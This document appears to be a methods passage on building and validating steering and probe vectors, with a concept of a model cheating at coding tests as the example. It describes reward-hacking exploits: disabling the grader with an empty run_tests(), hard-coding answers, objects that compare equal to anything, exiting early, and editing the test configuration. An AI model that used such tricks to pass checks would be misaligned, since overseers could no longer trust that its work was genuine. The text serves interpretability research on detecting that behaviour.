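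Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, sort solutions by their scores on the flawed tests used in training and on a complete set. A hack scores at least 80 percent on the flawed tests and under 10 percent on the complete ones. A "narrow-honest" solution also scores at least 80 percent on the flawed tests, but between 10 and 80 percent on the complete ones. With this group included, the solutions that satisfy the flawed tests are no longer all cheats. However, a cheat that fails the flawed tests is counted as an ordinary failure, like an honest mistake.

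Each further factor doubles the number of cells. Adding the edit's position, its length and the presence of a comment would make five factors and 32 cells. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which tests five ingredients of small language models, trains only 16 of the 32 combinations. It codes each ingredient as −1 or +1 and keeps the combinations whose product is +1. This separates individual and pairwise effects from one another, but the estimate of each ingredient's individual effect still includes the interaction among the other four, and repeating the runs can't separate the two. Two large effects combined in one estimate can also look like one small effect if they have opposite signs.

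The same idea works for the symbols a model outputs. Jayabahu used randomized codebooks, and Gao and colleagues averaged vectors over letter assignments.

### Null edits in the same place

The four answers above end in four different lines. With null edits, a researcher can keep the line the same and change what it does, by combining the original exercises with the earlier ones whose prompts name the grader `check_answer()`:

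(line − no line, grader is `run_tests()`) − (line − no line, grader is `check_answer()`)

Any effect the line has under both graders cancels, including the effects of its words, position and length. The remaining vector is the extra effect the line has when it disables the grader. In this design, cheating is the interaction between the line and the grader's name, because neither makes an answer a cheat on its own.

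This takes four times as many texts as averaging to reach the same precision. If activations vary independently around their cell averages with a spread of σ, and each cell has n texts, the typical error is 2σ/√n, compared with σ/√n for the averaged cheating effect.

A confound also remains. The name in the line matches a name in the prompt only when the answer cheats, so the vector could represent this repetition rather than the cheating. Another null edit, in which the exercise asks for an empty `run_tests()` as a placeholder, would break the link because the names would match even though the user requested the line.

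Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) ran a related check on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They built emotion vectors from stories and applied them to a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, changing only the dose, from safe to dangerous. The emotion scores, read from activations just before the model's reply, changed with the dose. Since almost all the words stay the same, this is good evidence that the vectors don't just track vocabulary. But if a larger number made every message more alarming, the vectors could be tracking the size of the number, so such a test also needs messages in which a large number is good news.

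### New wordings, new places and new kinds of edit

Varying the wording is easy, but it only averages out what differs between wordings. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) goes beyond synonyms by building each concept's direction from about three to eight sentences in English and Chinese. Some of these sentences only describe the concept, such as "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" for Paris. No single word then has to occur in every positive text. For cheating, the equivalent would be to use several programming languages and some tricks that never mention tests.

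Varying the edit's position works the same way. The `run_tests()` line can go anywhere outside the function, so half the pairs could have it above the solution. This averages out the position, but the line is still unrelated to the code around it. Removing that confound requires cheats that are spread through the solution itself.

Neither kind of variation shows whether a vector covers cheating in general. To test that, researchers can build the vector without one kind of edit and then test it on that kind. The environment of Beigi and colleagues would allow this, because a model can exploit it in three ways. It can return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the program before the tests finish, or change the test program's configuration file. A researcher could build the vector from two of these exploits, test it on the third, and repeat until each exploit has been left out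 once.

Even a good vector normally scores lower on a kind of cheat it wasn't built from. Suppose that each kind of cheat again adds g and a part of its own, all of length 1. A vector averaged over two kinds gives those kinds 1.5 points and a third kind 1 point. A vector with no general part would give the third kind 0 points. A vector that encodes a general concept can therefore score lower on the third kind, but not at chance. The drop from 0.990 to 0.671 in one of the *HACKTRACE* monitors falls between these cases.

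The test is laborious because each kind of cheat needs honest counterparts. It also can't detect a confound that all the kinds share, such as passing the grader or a comment that names the shortcut. Using more kinds of cheat helps with building the vector as well as testing it. Joshi and He found a similar benefit when they trained classifiers on more types of edit. In the example, the cosine with g rises from 0.82 with two kinds of cheat to 0.94 with eight.

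### Pairs the model writes itself

Hand-written pairs can differ from the model's own text in many ways, so a vector that works on them may not work in use. Model-written text avoids this problem, and its wording varies more than a template's. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, 12 on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average across all emotions. Using the same topics for every emotion balances the subject matter, but not other features that the model habitually associates with an emotion, such as a particular setting or sentence length.

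A researcher can sample many answers to one coding exercise and compare the cheating answers with the honest ones. The number of samples needed depends on how often the model cheats. The untrained model cheated in 0.09 percent of its answers in the original `run_tests()` environment, and at that rate collecting 100 cheats would take about 110,000 answers. Asking the model to cheat is much faster, but the request is a confound. The researcher can remove this confound by deleting the request and running the finished answer through the model again, though the requested cheats may still be more blatant than spontaneous ones.

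Freely written answers can also differ in length, style and quality, so researchers need to check whether these differences predict the label.

### How many placebos?

One placebo vector is too few, because a real vector that was no better than the placebos would still beat it half the time. It would beat all of 19 placebos only one time in 20. The placebo pairs should also differ by an edit of the same size and in the same location as the real pairs, such as an added logging line. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the concept with the effect of the edit's size and location.

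Random vectors are easier to make but can be misleading. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed the space spanned by eight emotion vectors from the activations of two small Qwen models. The models' accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell by 9.3 and 9.7 points, while removing random spaces with the same number of dimensions lowered it by less than one point. But removing the emotion space also changed the activations 6 and 23 times as much as removing a random one. When Khan and colleagues scaled down the emotion removal so that the changes were the same size, it lowered accuracy by only 2.4 and 1.1 points more than the random removal, so most of the gap came from the size of the change. They warn that a random space is not a substitute for other spaces derived from data, which a set of placebos would provide.

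Beating the placebos shows that the pairs contain something the recipe alone does not supply, but it doesn't show whether that is cheating or the topic of testing.

### Matching similar tokens

Some researchers try to clean or split a vector after they have collected the activations. Hiramatsu and colleagues start with two unpaired sets of texts. For each token's activation in the positive set, they find the most similar activation in a batch from the negative set and subtract it. An activation contains information about both the token and its context, so subtracting a similar token's activation should leave mainly the difference in context.

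Shuffling partners doesn't change a difference vector when each text has exactly one partner, but this method can pair one negative token with many positive ones, which can change the average. For a localized edit, the result depends on what the negative set contains. If the honest answers include `def run_tests(): pass` as a null edit, the cheating line can match the same words in an honest context. Otherwise, the nearest token will come from another definition, and the difference will still encode which words were used. Matching can also remove part of the concept from the difference, since the most similar activation may already contain part of it.

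Hiramatsu and colleagues then train a small sparse autoencoder that represents each difference as a sum of about four of 16 directions. They steer with each direction, have a language model describe the effect, and discard directions that look irrelevant or redundant. They tried this on two contrasts, biomedical versus general answers and unsafe versus safe answers, at two layers of two models.

One surviving direction from the biomedical contrast simply made Llama 3.1 8B use the word "patients" often. Others concerned cell signalling or clinical treatment. Labelling the original vector "biomedicine" would therefore miss that part of it acts at the level of individual words.

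They measured a direction's consistency by steering answers to 128 instructions with it and comparing the concepts that another model identified in those answers. The average similarity was higher for the separate directions than for the ordinary difference vector in seven of eight settings. Part of this advantage comes from the filter used to select the directions. When they replaced the autoencoder's directions with 16 randomly chosen differences and applied the same filter, the differences that passed scored higher than the ordinary vector in five of the seven settings where any passed. But only 13 random differences passed in total, compared with 36 of the autoencoder's directions. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a dataset, scored higher than the autoencoder in five of the eight settings, though it found different concepts.

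They also found that the unsafe vector contained directions for refusing requests. Removing these directions changed the vector's steering effect, mostly at the earlier layer, so at least some of the parts affect behaviour. However, the split varies somewhat with the random seed, and using 128 directions gave finer concepts than using 16. Language models made most of the judgements, and there were no human labels to check them against.

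### Splitting shifts that contain several concepts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) proves when such a split can recover the true concepts. Its pairs may differ in several unknown concepts at once, and the autoencoder has to reconstruct each difference using as few directions as possible.

The proof assumes that activations depend linearly on concepts and that the directions of the changing concepts are linearly independent. It also requires that, for any two concepts, some pairs change one but not the other. The `run_tests()` pairs fail this condition because cheating and touching test code always change together.

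The proof also assumes that the amounts of change vary continuously, so that pairs changing both cheating and test code contain the cheating direction c and the test-code direction t in different proportions and need two numbers to describe. A line that is simply present or absent may not vary in this way. Suppose it doesn't, and that 90 percent of pairs change both, 5 percent change only cheating, and 5 percent change only test code. Describing the pairs with c and t takes an average of 1.9 nonzero numbers per pair, while describing them with c + t and c takes only 1.05, because a single number covers the most common change. The autoencoder would then learn the mixture c + t instead of t. To reduce this risk, the four kinds of answer should appear in balanced numbers, and it would help to include partial cheats, such as disabling one test out of five.

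The table shows how closely the learned directions matched the concept labels in Gemma 2 2B, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Data | Shift autoencoder | Best ordinary autoencoder | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correlated concepts, one changing per pair | 0.905 | 0.576 | 0.775 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Sycophancy | 0.707 | 0.634 | 1.000 |
| Refusal | 0.623 | 0.612 | 0.900 |
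| Biographies | 0.823 | 0.777 | 0.973 |

The advantage is large in the first row, which comes from simple word pairs built to meet the theory's conditions. The advantage is smaller on the four realistic datasets, where the labelled probe does better. But even the probe's score of 1.000 for sycophancy could come from a confound that coincides with the label.

### Removing what varies in neutral text

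Sofroniew and colleagues noticed that things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected their emotion vectors' scores. They therefore ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the main directions along which these activations varied, taking just enough to explain 50 percent of the variance. If the columns of U are these directions, the cleaned vector is

v′ = v − U Uᵀ v

They write that confounds from the dataset probably remain. The cleaning made the scores less noisy from token to token, but their main qualitative findings held without it.

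For the cheating vector, the neutral texts would have to be honest code, some with tests and some without, because the procedure can't find t unless the texts vary in whether they touch test code. Even then, it might miss t. If half the programs have tests and t has length 3, this difference contributes 0.25 · 3² = 2.25 to the variance. If all the other differences between programs contribute 100, t may not be among the main directions. The crossed design estimates t directly, even if t explains little of the variance. Cleaning can also remove part of the concept if the neutral texts happen to vary along it.

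Khan and colleagues tested the procedure more directly. It raised the AUROC for recognising emotions in new comments, averaged over layers and emotions, from 0.616 to 0.883 in the smaller Qwen model and from 0.611 to 0.891 in the larger one. At the layers they used for later experiments, one direction explained over 99 percent of the neutral variance, so the procedure removed only that direction. It also improved steering. At the highest steering strength, the cleaned vector for positive versus negative emotion moved the models' judgement of tweets about four times as far as the original vector did.

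A probe that predicted sentiment from the eight emotion scores didn't benefit. On tweets, its accuracy fell from 88.7 to 88.0 percent in the smaller model and from 90.7 to 90.1 percent in the larger, probably because a trained probe can already cancel a shared nuisance direction, as in the example with truth and formality.

*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used 250 neutral stories for the same purpose in a study of simulated legal cases. On new stories after cleaning, the correct emotion ranked 3.9 out of 23 on average, compared with 12 for random guessing. The vectors clearly distinguish the emotions, but we can't tell whether cleaning helped without the rank before cleaning.

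### The evidence each claim needs

The table lists the least evidence that would support each of four claims, with cheating as the example. Every test uses a frozen vector.

| Claim about the vector | Least evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Detects the edit | On new exercises, answers with null edits score higher than honest answers without them. |
| Detects the concept in this task | On new exercises with new wordings, hard-coded answers score higher than honest answers that add a test, by a wider margin than with any of about 20 placebo vectors. |
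| Detects the concept across tasks | Cheating texts score higher than honest ones for kinds of cheating and subjects that the pairs left out. The honest texts share the cheating texts' vocabulary. |
| Controls behaviour through the concept | Steering changes how often the model cheats in ways that the pairs left out, while its ability to solve exercises stays about the same. The test-touching vector and placebos of equal length have much smaller effects on cheating. |
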